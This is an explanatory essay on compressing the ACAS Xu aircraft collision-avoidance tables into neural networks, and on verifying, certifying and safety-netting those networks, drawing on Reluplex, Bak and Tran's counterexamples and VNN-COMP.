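The network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table it was trained to copy, and it alerted less often. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's scores changing continuously, whereas the table gives the same answer around each grid point and then jumps. As a result, the network sometimes alerts slightly earlier. In one simulated encounter, the earlier alert let the aircraft pass safely in front of the intruder, while the aircraft following the table turned too late.

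The size of the advantage is uncertain. If all encounters had equal weight, the probabilities would correspond to about 232 NMACs for the table and 191 for the network, a difference of roughly 40 in 1.5 million encounters. The encounter set also concentrates on near misses. A system that alerts earlier can produce more unnecessary alerts, and according to the paper, further analysis is needed to establish whether the network would still alert less often across a broader range of encounters.

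A low NMAC rate is also weak evidence that a copy is faithful. The origami version with seven sub-tables changed the best advisory in 6% of states, yet it had fewer NMACs than the original because it alerted much more often. If the table is the requirement, every disagreement with it is a failure to comply, even one that prevents a collision. A developer who prefers the network's behaviour would have to change the requirement and justify the change.

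### Forty-five small networks

In the 2018 paper, the single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. This was too slow, because the system may face 30 intruders and has to evaluate hundreds of states within the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues first tried deleting the connections with the smallest weights, but removing 60% of them doubled the error. They then divided the table by its nine values of τ and five previous advisories and trained a separate network on each of the 45 parts. Each network has about 11,000 parameters, and the program runs only one network for each state. Together, the 45 networks were about the same size as the single network, and the program ran slightly faster than the table.

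The team had meanwhile revised the table to reduce "split" advisories, in which the system declares the conflict over and then has to alert again. The team tested the revised table and three generations of small networks on 10 million encounters.

| Version | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
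| First 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Penalty moved outside the networks | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Training adjusted for run-time costs | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first set had 25% more NMACs than the table. One cause was a penalty for ending an alert while the two aircraft, if they flew straight on, would pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty creates a sharp step in the scores, which a small network can't reproduce without losing accuracy elsewhere. The team removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to calculate the closest distance and apply the penalty to the network's output. A reviewer can therefore read this part of the behaviour as a short formula and trace it to a requirement.

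The other cause was the asymmetric loss. Designers tune ACAS Xu by adding "online costs" to the scores at run time, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too soon. But the asymmetric loss widens the gap between the best advisory and the next best, so adding the same online costs often didn't change the network's choice. The team fixed this by adding the online costs before identifying the best advisory for training. The final networks had 1.4% fewer NMACs than the revised table and slightly more reversals.

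### What was lost

Even the original network preserved the best advisory better than the rest of the ranking. Julian and colleagues found that the order of the top two advisories changed in 23.83% of states, and the order of all five in 37.94%. The lower ranks can matter when the program combines scores from several possible states or several intruders, but not when the state is certain and there is one intruder. In the weighted example above, the winning advisory was second best in the more likely state.

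*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between five of the 45 networks and ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where no turn was needed, but in only 57–70% of states where one was needed. Some of the disagreement may come from version differences. The tables in this comparison have ten values of τ and about 450 million states, while the networks cover nine values and the 2016 table had 120 million states. The comparison therefore shows that these networks cannot replace those tables, but not how much of the disagreement came from training.

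Boniol and colleagues also compressed the tables without changing any advisories. They used binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees with identical branches merged, so each repeated pattern is stored once. They wrote each input as a string of binary digits, using a code in which neighbouring grid values differ by one digit, and used a tool to search for the order of checking the digits that gave the smallest diagram. Each of the five tables, one for each previous advisory, shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. They translated the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C and checked the program against every table entry. The program took 0.45 microseconds on average on a desktop computer, compared with 1.58 for a network.

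The diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores, so they can't handle several intruders the way ACAS Xu does. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the best advisory's score would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. The diagrams still weaken the original case for the networks, because an exact copy of the advisories needs only a few megabytes per table.

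### How the tables reach an aircraft

RTCA's standards are DO-385 for ACAS Xa and DO-386 for ACAS Xu, and their European equivalents are ED-256 and ED-275. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018) has one volume of performance requirements and one of algorithm descriptions. Manufacturers may choose their own programming language and hardware as long as they preserve the intended output. They do not have to derive the scores themselves. The algorithm description reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, leaves out how the designers optimised the tables.

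A manufacturer's main task is therefore to show that its product matches the published logic. *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation* (2019) describes a tool that helps generate cases for the ACAS X test suite, which provides part of the evidence for this match. The stored data can be simpler to check because a computer can compare the file on the aircraft with the reference file number by number.

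In the United States, manufacturers then seek approval under a Technical Standard Order, the FAA's minimum standard for a type of equipment. Maggard explains that the order for ACAS Xa classifies a missing or incorrect advisory as a hazardous failure. Software that could cause such a failure must meet level B of DO-178C, which is one level stricter than the level the runway-sign team addressed. But the FAA allows a higher probability of failure than usual at level B, because pilots and air traffic controllers also watch for conflicts.

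RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)* may permit a network, because it allows a manufacturer to depart from some requirements if it shows that another implementation performs equally well and still works with other aircraft's systems. Simulations like those above could support the manufacturer's case. But a network would still have to meet the DO-178C objectives for its software level.

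ACAS Xa has advanced further than ACAS Xu. The FAA's order took effect in February 2020, but Maggard reported in September 2023 that no manufacturer had applied for approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* allows large aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa instead of the current version of TCAS II. The International Federation of Airworthiness now describes ACAS Xa as in service on commercial aircraft.

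ACAS Xu flew in tests on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, and EUROCAE lists the ACAS Xu standard as published in March 2021, with a revision planned for June 2026. The European requirement to carry a collision-avoidance system does not apply to unmanned aircraft. In the United States, new FAA standards for detect-and-avoid systems and air-to-air radar took effect in February 2026. They include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. Publishing a standard does not approve any product built to it, although Boniol and colleagues call the ACAS Xu tables "certified".

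There is no public evidence that any fielded system uses the networks. In 2018, Julian and colleagues wrote that using neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics was unprecedented. Many researchers now use simplified open-source versions of the networks. Christensen and colleagues describe these versions as proofs of concept and warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a production system.

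### Enumerable but not legible

The approval process for the tables does not require anyone to understand them by reading them. Reading 600 million scores at one per second without a break would take a person 19 years, while a computer checking a million per second would finish in ten minutes. The tables are enumerable, meaning that they contain a finite number of cases and a program can check every one, but they are not legible, because a person cannot read them and explain in general terms what the system will do and why.

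A program can go through every entry in the table and confirm that the file is undamaged, that mirror-image encounters receive mirror-image advice, or that the best advisory is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is within a given distance. It can also list every exception for an engineer to examine. But a single score, such as −12.6, combines the consequences of every way the encounter might continue, and an engineer can't tell from the score alone which of them mattered. The reasons for the score are in the model's penalties and probabilities, which are far shorter than the table and which people can debate.

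Turning the table into code does not make it readable. One of Boniol and colleagues' diagrams has 483,638 nodes. Because 30 binary digits describe the whole state, an engineer can trace a single encounter through the diagram and see exactly which tests led to the advisory. But no reviewer could read 1.5 million lines of such tests and judge whether the overall policy is sensible.

The network is harder to check than the table. A program can compare the network's answers with the table's at every grid point, but between those points the network computes new scores, while the table reuses the nearest entry. Checking the network everywhere therefore requires a proof that covers whole ranges of inputs. Checking individual advisories, whether from the table or the network, also does not show whether a sequence of them will keep two moving aircraft apart.

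## What was proved about the ACAS Xu networks, and what was not

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that can rule out a wrong advisory across a whole range of inputs, including those between the table's grid points, and tested it on the 45 small ACAS Xu networks. The paper describes these networks as an early prototype, so a proof or counterexample found for them may not apply to a finished product.

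### How Reluplex works

Each of the 45 networks has 300 hidden nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged, making the node active, and replaces a negative one with zero, making it inactive. If an engineer knew which nodes were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could quickly find out whether any input in a given range produces a given output. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive nodes, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case.

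Like other proof tools, Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. *Reluplex* illustrates the search on a tiny network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y. Let p and q be the sums that enter the two nodes, and P and Q the values that leave them. The network then consists of three linear constraints,

p = x, q = −x, y = P + Q,

and two ReLU constraints,

P = max(0, p), Q = max(0, q).

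Here, Reluplex checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero and fixes violated constraints one at a time. It treats the ReLU's input and output as separate variables, so they can temporarily violate the ReLU constraint.

| Step | x | p | P | q | Q | y | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
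| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y should equal P + Q |
| Raise P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | P should equal max(0, p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p should equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q should equal −x |
| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The search ends with x = 0.5, without assuming that any node is active or inactive. If an output of 0.5 or more were a wrong advisory, this input would be the counterexample.

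For the same network, Reluplex can prove that no input between −0.4 and 0.4 produces an output of at least 0.5. P and Q can each be as high as 0.4, so these bounds alone would allow an output of 0.8. To rule that out, Reluplex can split the problem into two cases. If the first node is active, x is not negative, so Q is zero and y is at most 0.4. If the node is inactive, x is not positive, so P is zero and y is again at most 0.4.

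Each split can double the work, so Reluplex splits on a node only after five attempts to repair it. It also keeps tightening the bounds on the other variables, which can show that a node is always active or always inactive. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the nodes often settled all the others. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers solved three.

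### Ten properties of the 45 networks

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that a sensible collision-avoidance system should have. These networks give the best advisory the lowest score, whereas the table described earlier gave it the highest.

| Property | Requirement | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 networks proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
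| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 network proved, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 networks proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | The same, for another situation with the intruder directly ahead | 42 networks proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 network proved | 5.4 |
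| 6, 9, 10 | Advice is consistent within a particular region of inputs | 1 network proved for each | 50.1, 27.7, 5.5 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 network | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample on 1 network | 11.1 |

Property 1 took the longest. The 41 proofs needed about 394,500 seconds in total, or roughly two hours and 40 minutes per network.

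The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network and the table disagree. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. If the table is the requirement, the network clearly fails it, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.

The team made the opposite decision about the 35 counterexamples to property 2. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get another turn advisory even when the intruder is far away. The team judged this acceptable, which means the property was too strict. Verification often exposes a bad requirement, but here the team excused the behaviour only after the networks had failed. An assessor would want the relaxed requirement justified independently of how the networks behave.

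Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the inputs could change the advisory. They took five arbitrary inputs to one network and let every measurement vary by up to 0.1 on the network's internal scale. For three of the inputs, they proved the advisory could not change. For the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter it, but a change of 0.025 could not. They could prove this kind of robustness for all inputs at once only on smaller networks.

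The ten properties rule out only a few kinds of mistake, so a network could satisfy all ten and still disagree with the table in many of the states where the table calls for a turn.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning each concerns one output for one input. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, because it depends on how the controller and the aircraft affect each other over time. Properties 3 and 4 require a turn when the intruder is straight ahead, but they don't specify a direction. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy both properties while the aircraft flew almost straight at the intruder.

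Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks and present a way to prove the closed-loop property. They divide all possible encounters into cells, each covering a small range of positions and headings. For each cell, a verification tool called ReluVal finds every advisory the network could give within it. The equations of motion then determine which cells the encounter could enter one second later. The calculation starts with the cells in which an encounter can begin and repeatedly adds the cells that can be reached from them. If the set of reachable cells stops growing without including a near mid-air collision, no encounter can end in one, however long it lasts.

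The method deliberately errs on the side of caution by treating any advisory found in a cell as possible everywhere in that cell. A "safe" verdict therefore holds for the real network, provided the aircraft move as assumed. But if the method finds a collision, the cause may only be that the cells are too large.

Some ACAS X systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified ones, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. HorizontalCAS gives turn advisories like those of ACAS Xu, but its networks solve a much smaller problem.

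| | ACAS Xu prototype | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45 | 40 |
| Hidden nodes per network | 300 | 125 |
| Aircraft's own speed | 100–1,200 ft/s | 200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0–1,200 ft/s | 185 ft/s |
| Greatest distance to the intruder | 60,760 ft | 50,000 ft |

The horizontal proof needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries to ReluVal and 227 hours of processor time. It guaranteed a separation of at least 1,046 feet if the intruder flew straight and the aircraft turned at exactly the expected rate. When the limits on the turn rates were loosened slightly, a near mid-air collision became reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to alert more readily, and the new ones remained provably safe when turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second.

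The proof failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, and also when position measurements could be wrong by 5%. With that measurement error, many cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the method could not rule out a network that kept reversing its advice until the aircraft met.

Reversals were also a problem for VerticalCAS. Its proof, which assumed that the intruder stayed level, still held when the aircraft's acceleration differed from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared. It failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. The system might advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb, then reverse that advice once the aircraft had passed above the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule outside the networks that prevents a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded. A reviewer can read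 that rule and trace it to a requirement, as with the 4,000-foot penalty that the ACAS Xu team had moved out of its networks.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof for the 45 prototype networks at every speed in their operating range. To make the task as easy as possible for the networks, they assumed that sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A failure under these conditions therefore can't be attributed to a slow pilot or an unpredictable intruder.

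One method rounds the state of the encounter before the network receives it. The first attempt rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Rounding leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its 300 nodes.

The search starts from the near mid-air collisions and works backwards. Bak and Tran divided all the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups:

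4 positions × 11 own speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 vertical cases.

In one vertical case the aircraft stay at the same altitude, and in the other they lose vertical separation as the encounter unfolds.

Suppose the aircraft was following a "weak left" advisory just before the collision. The equations of motion give its position and heading one second earlier. The program rounds that earlier state and runs the network on it. If the network gives "strong right" instead, this history is impossible and the program discards it. Otherwise the program goes back another second. If the program discards every history, the collision can't happen. If a history reaches back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a path from a normal start to a collision.

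Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If the replay didn't end in a collision, they made the rounding finer and searched again. When they tried to cover the whole operating range, they usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute.

In one case, the aircraft carrying the system was slow, and it collided even though the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this. Another case was a tail-chase, in which the intruder came from behind. The aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system told it to turn, which steered it back in front of the intruder.

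The tail-chase is more troubling than a late alert because the system caused the danger. Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing how many near mid-air collisions occur with and without it in many simulations. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. An assessor looking for harmful unintended functions would need to know about those cases, however rare.

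In a third counterexample, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction of the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause of the fault.

One proof covers only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It shows that, under the same ideal assumptions, the rounded system never has a near mid-air collision in that speed range. The proof used finer rounding of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, and checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Extending the speed range down to 950 feet per second revealed a real counterexample at 964 feet per second.

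The restricted proof has little practical value for an unmanned aircraft, because 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises. The proof also covers only the rounded system, so it would apply to an aircraft only if the aircraft's software rounded its inputs in the same way. Bak and Tran checked for collisions once per second, but two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision could be missed between checks. They note that enlarging the zone would fix this. The problem doesn't affect the counterexamples, because those collisions occur at moments that the program did check.

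Bak and Tran also tested the larger ACAS Xu networks at the two fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS. The system with rounded inputs passed in about a minute, compared with 227 processor-hours for the earlier method. The comparison overstates the gain, because the new method ran on a server with many processors and the earlier proof covered unrounded inputs, but rounding still greatly reduces the computation needed.

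### Why random simulation missed most of the danger

The ACAS Xu team had tested its first network on 1.5 million encounters, weighted to resemble real air traffic. To see whether simulation could have revealed the same faults, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each vertical case. They used their own ideal assumptions and drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range.

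| | Same altitude throughout | Losing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million encounters | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Own speed in a collision found by the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When the two aircraft were at the same altitude, about one simulated encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision. A batch of simulations would reveal that the system was unsafe but would be misleading about when. In the simulated collisions, the aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998, so an engineer might conclude that only slow aircraft were at risk. When vertical separation was changing, most batches contained no collisions.

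A backward search can find a path to a collision, but it can't show how often collisions would happen in service. Some of the speeds involved may be rare in real airspace. If the authority accepts a small risk of collision, as it must for any system that faces noisy sensors and manoeuvring intruders, approval needs evidence about both which collisions are possible and how likely they are.

### Whether the table has the same faults

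Bak and Tran's experiments ran only the networks, so they don't establish whether the table would have prevented these collisions. Some of the faults may come from the table. The networks' operating range matches the range of their training data, so if an alert comes too late because that range is too short, the networks could have inherited the fault from the table. The designers also built the table to minimise an expected penalty, not to rule out every collision, and some near mid-air collisions occurred when the ACAS Xu team tested it in simulation.

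The fault at 180 degrees seems more likely to have come from the compression. A table can store the same scores at both ends of the range, but a network won't necessarily compute the same scores from such different inputs. The tail-chase could have come from either source.

Replaying the counterexamples with the table would show whether it causes the same tail-chase in those encounters. If it does, the network copied its requirement correctly and the requirement is unsafe. The backward search would also work on the table itself, because choosing the nearest grid point is already a form of rounding. Other researchers have used hybrid-systems proofs, which combine a controller's decisions with the physics of flight, to find regions where following an ACAS X table is safe.

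### Proofs about exact numbers and programs that round

A mathematical proof normally treats a network's weights and scores as exact numbers, but the computer running the network rounds them. The verification tool may round its calculations too. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 times it rearranged its equations, it measured the accumulated error and rebuilt them if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues concede that these precautions increase confidence but don't guarantee a correct result.

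Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this problem occurs in practice. They searched systematically for inputs that contradict a verifier's robustness claims, and found them for a network trained by others. The verifier was "complete", meaning that in principle it should always reach the right answer. They also constructed networks that made a less exact verifier give wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must either model every rounding step accurately or allow for the largest error that rounding could cause.

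For ACAS Xu, a rounding error matters most where two advisories have almost the same score. If a proof shows only that "weak left" scores better than "clear of conflict", a difference in the tenth decimal place could reverse their order on the aircraft's computer. A proof that the scores differ by more than the possible rounding error would be safer. The error budget in the helicopter study uses the same idea, but its margin comes from a set of samples instead of a proof.

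In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), the same two researchers proposed avoiding the problem with a layer, placed in front of the network, that rounds every input to one of a fixed set of values. An engineer can then run the network on every possible rounded input and check each output. Bak and Tran later extended this idea from single advisories to whole encounters.

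The check runs the network instead of analysing it, so the outputs the engineer observes already include the effects of rounding inside the network. The engineer must still run the check on the aircraft's computer or on one that produces the same results. The network's size and design matter little, apart from the time needed to run it.

Rounding works for a controller that receives a few measurements, because a computer can run through every combination of five rounded measurements. It does not work for a controller that receives camera images. A 128 by 128 pixel image like those in the runway-sign study would have 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ versions even if each pixel could only be black or white.

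Rounding also makes the network behave like a table again. Jia and Rinard note that rounding is equivalent to using the nearest grid point, which gives acceptable accuracy in simulation. The developer keeps the small file but loses the smooth change in scores that the ACAS Xu team credited for the first network's lower collision rate. The result is a compressed table that a program can check completely, although a person still can't read it.

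### Verification tools in 2026

The running times of 2017 are no longer typical. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual contest, VNN-COMP, which still includes the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu part has 186 questions, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. A tool scores nothing on a question if it takes longer than 116 seconds, which is about one eightieth of the average time Reluplex needed to prove property 1.

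α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. It uses graphics processors to handle many cases at once, calculating upper and lower bounds for the nodes and splitting a problem into parts when the bounds are too loose. Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Some questions have become so easy that another team contributed ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites old test networks, including those of ACAS Xu, to make them harder to verify without changing the function they compute.

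Image networks remain difficult to verify. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, whereas one image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Another part of the competition uses six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. The organisers report that α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about them within 1,000 seconds each. For the hardest of the six networks, it failed to settle 14%. Each question concerns only small changes to the pixels of a single image, a much narrower property than recognising every runway sign in every kind of weather.

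Faster tools also have to be correct. In the competition, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of properties designed to expose faulty tools. Every property is false, but the counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug.

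In 2026 the organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions had accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. An input must now lie exactly within the range, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still earns its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

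This matters for approval because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on a single input, whereas accepting a claim that no bad input exists means trusting the tool that produced it. To get credit for such a claim, a developer would need either tool qualification, which is evidence that the tool can be trusted, or a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. Katz and colleagues listed checkable proofs as future work in 2017.

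VNN-COMP also still uses the open-loop ACAS Xu properties from 2017. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks that control moving systems. Sasaki (2026) describes it as complementary to VNN-COMP because it tests closed-loop behaviour.

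## Keeping the table to correct the network

A developer who wants a small file and the table's exact advice can add a safety net to the network. The safety net stores the table's answer for every input where nobody has shown that the network matches the table. The program checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no answer there.

### A ten-cell example

Suppose a table has ten cells and one input, the distance to the intruder in thousands of feet. It advises a turn at distances of 1 to 4 and no turn at 5 to 10. A network trained on this table computes 3.6 minus the distance and advises a turn if the result is positive.

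| Distance | Table | Network's result | Network's advice | Entry in the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn | 2.6 | turn | – |
| 2 | turn | 1.6 | turn | – |
| 3 | turn | 0.6 | turn | – |
| 4 | turn | −0.4 | no turn | turn |
| 5 | no turn | −1.4 | no turn | – |
| 6 to 10 | no turn | −2.4 to −6.4 | no turn | – |

Before the aircraft flies, the developer runs the network on all ten cells, finds the mismatch at 4 and stores the table's answer for that cell. In flight, the program rounds the measured distance to the nearest cell. A distance of 4.3 becomes 4, which has a stored answer, so the program uses that answer and the aircraft turns. A distance of 7.2 becomes 7, which has no stored answer, so the program runs the network and the aircraft flies on.

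The rounding is part of the design. If the program used the raw distance of 3.8, it would find no entry in the store, and the network would compute −0.2 and advise no turn, although the advice in the nearest cell is to turn.

A less accurate network requires a larger store, but the system still matches the table in every cell. For example, a network that never advised a turn would require four stored entries instead of one.

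### Checking the space between grid points

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) introduced safety nets for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. To check whole regions instead of single points, they divided the inputs into boxes with table entries at the corners and worked out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside each box. A box passed if the table gave each of those advisories at one or more of its corners. Boxes that failed went into the store.

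To keep the task manageable, they fixed the aircraft's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and considered only encounters in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. That left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. They first used DeepPoly, a tool based on abstract interpretation, which carries upper and lower bounds through the network. The bounds always contain the true output, so DeepPoly can prove that a box passes, but a box it fails to prove may still pass because the bounds can be too loose. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then settled the remaining boxes in 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network design.

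Christensen and colleagues report that the two designs they selected agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time, and that the stored boxes took up less than 200 kB. High agreement is easy to reach at long range, because about 95% of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict", and a network that always gave that advisory would do as well there. Below 5,000 feet the share is only 15%, and the networks' accuracy fell as the range shortened.

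The test for each box is also looser than exact agreement. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. In the others, it may give any of the corner advisories. In the ten-cell example, the box from 3 to 4 fails because the table gives "turn" at both ends and the network stops advising a turn at 3.6. The box from 4 to 5 passes whatever the network does, because the table's advice differs at the two ends. If the table gave "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, a network that switched back and forth between them inside the box would pass.

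Damour and colleagues chose the two speeds because they considered them the worst case in most situations and the decisions at lower speeds similar. But most of the collisions in Bak and Tran's simulations involved a slow aircraft, so the lower speeds need a separate check. Covering every speed would mean 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. The exact solvers would need eight to ten months at the same rate.

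### Two complete safety nets

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center released the first open-source safety nets. They built them for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for their closed-loop proofs. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the table's answer wherever the network's answer differed, rather than proving anything about boxes.

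| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers and nodes per layer | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of grid points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

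The team trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is acceptable here because the program rounds every input to a grid point the network has already seen. Normally it would be a serious mistake, because it hides how a network performs on new inputs. The team also trained the networks to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing all the scores. For VerticalCAS, this cut the typical share of points in the store at least tenfold, especially for small networks.

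Christensen and colleagues suspect that the jump from −180 to 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran had linked to a collision, causes many of the errors in the horizontal networks. They propose giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which do not jump. In a safety net, such errors take up memory but do not produce a wrong advisory at a grid point.

The paper compares its totals with the 4 GiB or more it gives for the table-based system, and reports a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS. But HorizontalCAS is a far smaller problem than ACAS Xu. A plain list with one byte for the best advisory at each grid point would take about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one, in each case less than the safety net. The vertical store uses about 280 bytes per entry, much of it overhead. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact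 format would shrink the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB. The study shows that the system can match the table exactly, but not that a network is the best way to save memory.

Boniol and colleagues cite an estimate of about 65 MB for the networks and safety net that replace one ACAS Xu table, with one of the inputs held fixed. Their own exact decision diagrams need less than 3 MB per table.

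### When the table is the specification

The case for certifying a safety net rests on treating the table as the specification. Every entry is then a requirement with a definite pass or fail, which the runway-sign team lacked. Running the system on every entry tests every requirement. It also addresses innocuity, the absence of harmful unintended functions, because the tests show what the network does at every grid point. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues set out this reasoning in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. Christensen and colleagues argue that this approach also satisfies several of EASA's proposed objectives for learned components, including one on how much worse a network may perform on inputs outside its training data.

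An assessor could check the result by repeating the run on all 36.5 million points of the vertical system, which would take less than half an hour at 46 microseconds each. The assessor would need to use the aircraft's own computer, because rounding can differ between computers.

But the guarantee covers only the grid points, and real encounters almost never fall exactly on one. HorizontalCAS has grid points at 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so rounding can move a distant intruder by up to 4,000 feet, and its angles are 9 degrees apart. Christensen and colleagues say that the original table-based systems interpolate, blending the scores of neighbouring grid points, and that they deliberately departed from this by rounding. Boniol and colleagues say that ACAS Xu uses the nearest point. If the reference system interpolates, the safety net can give different advice from it between grid points, even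 if it matches the table at every grid point.

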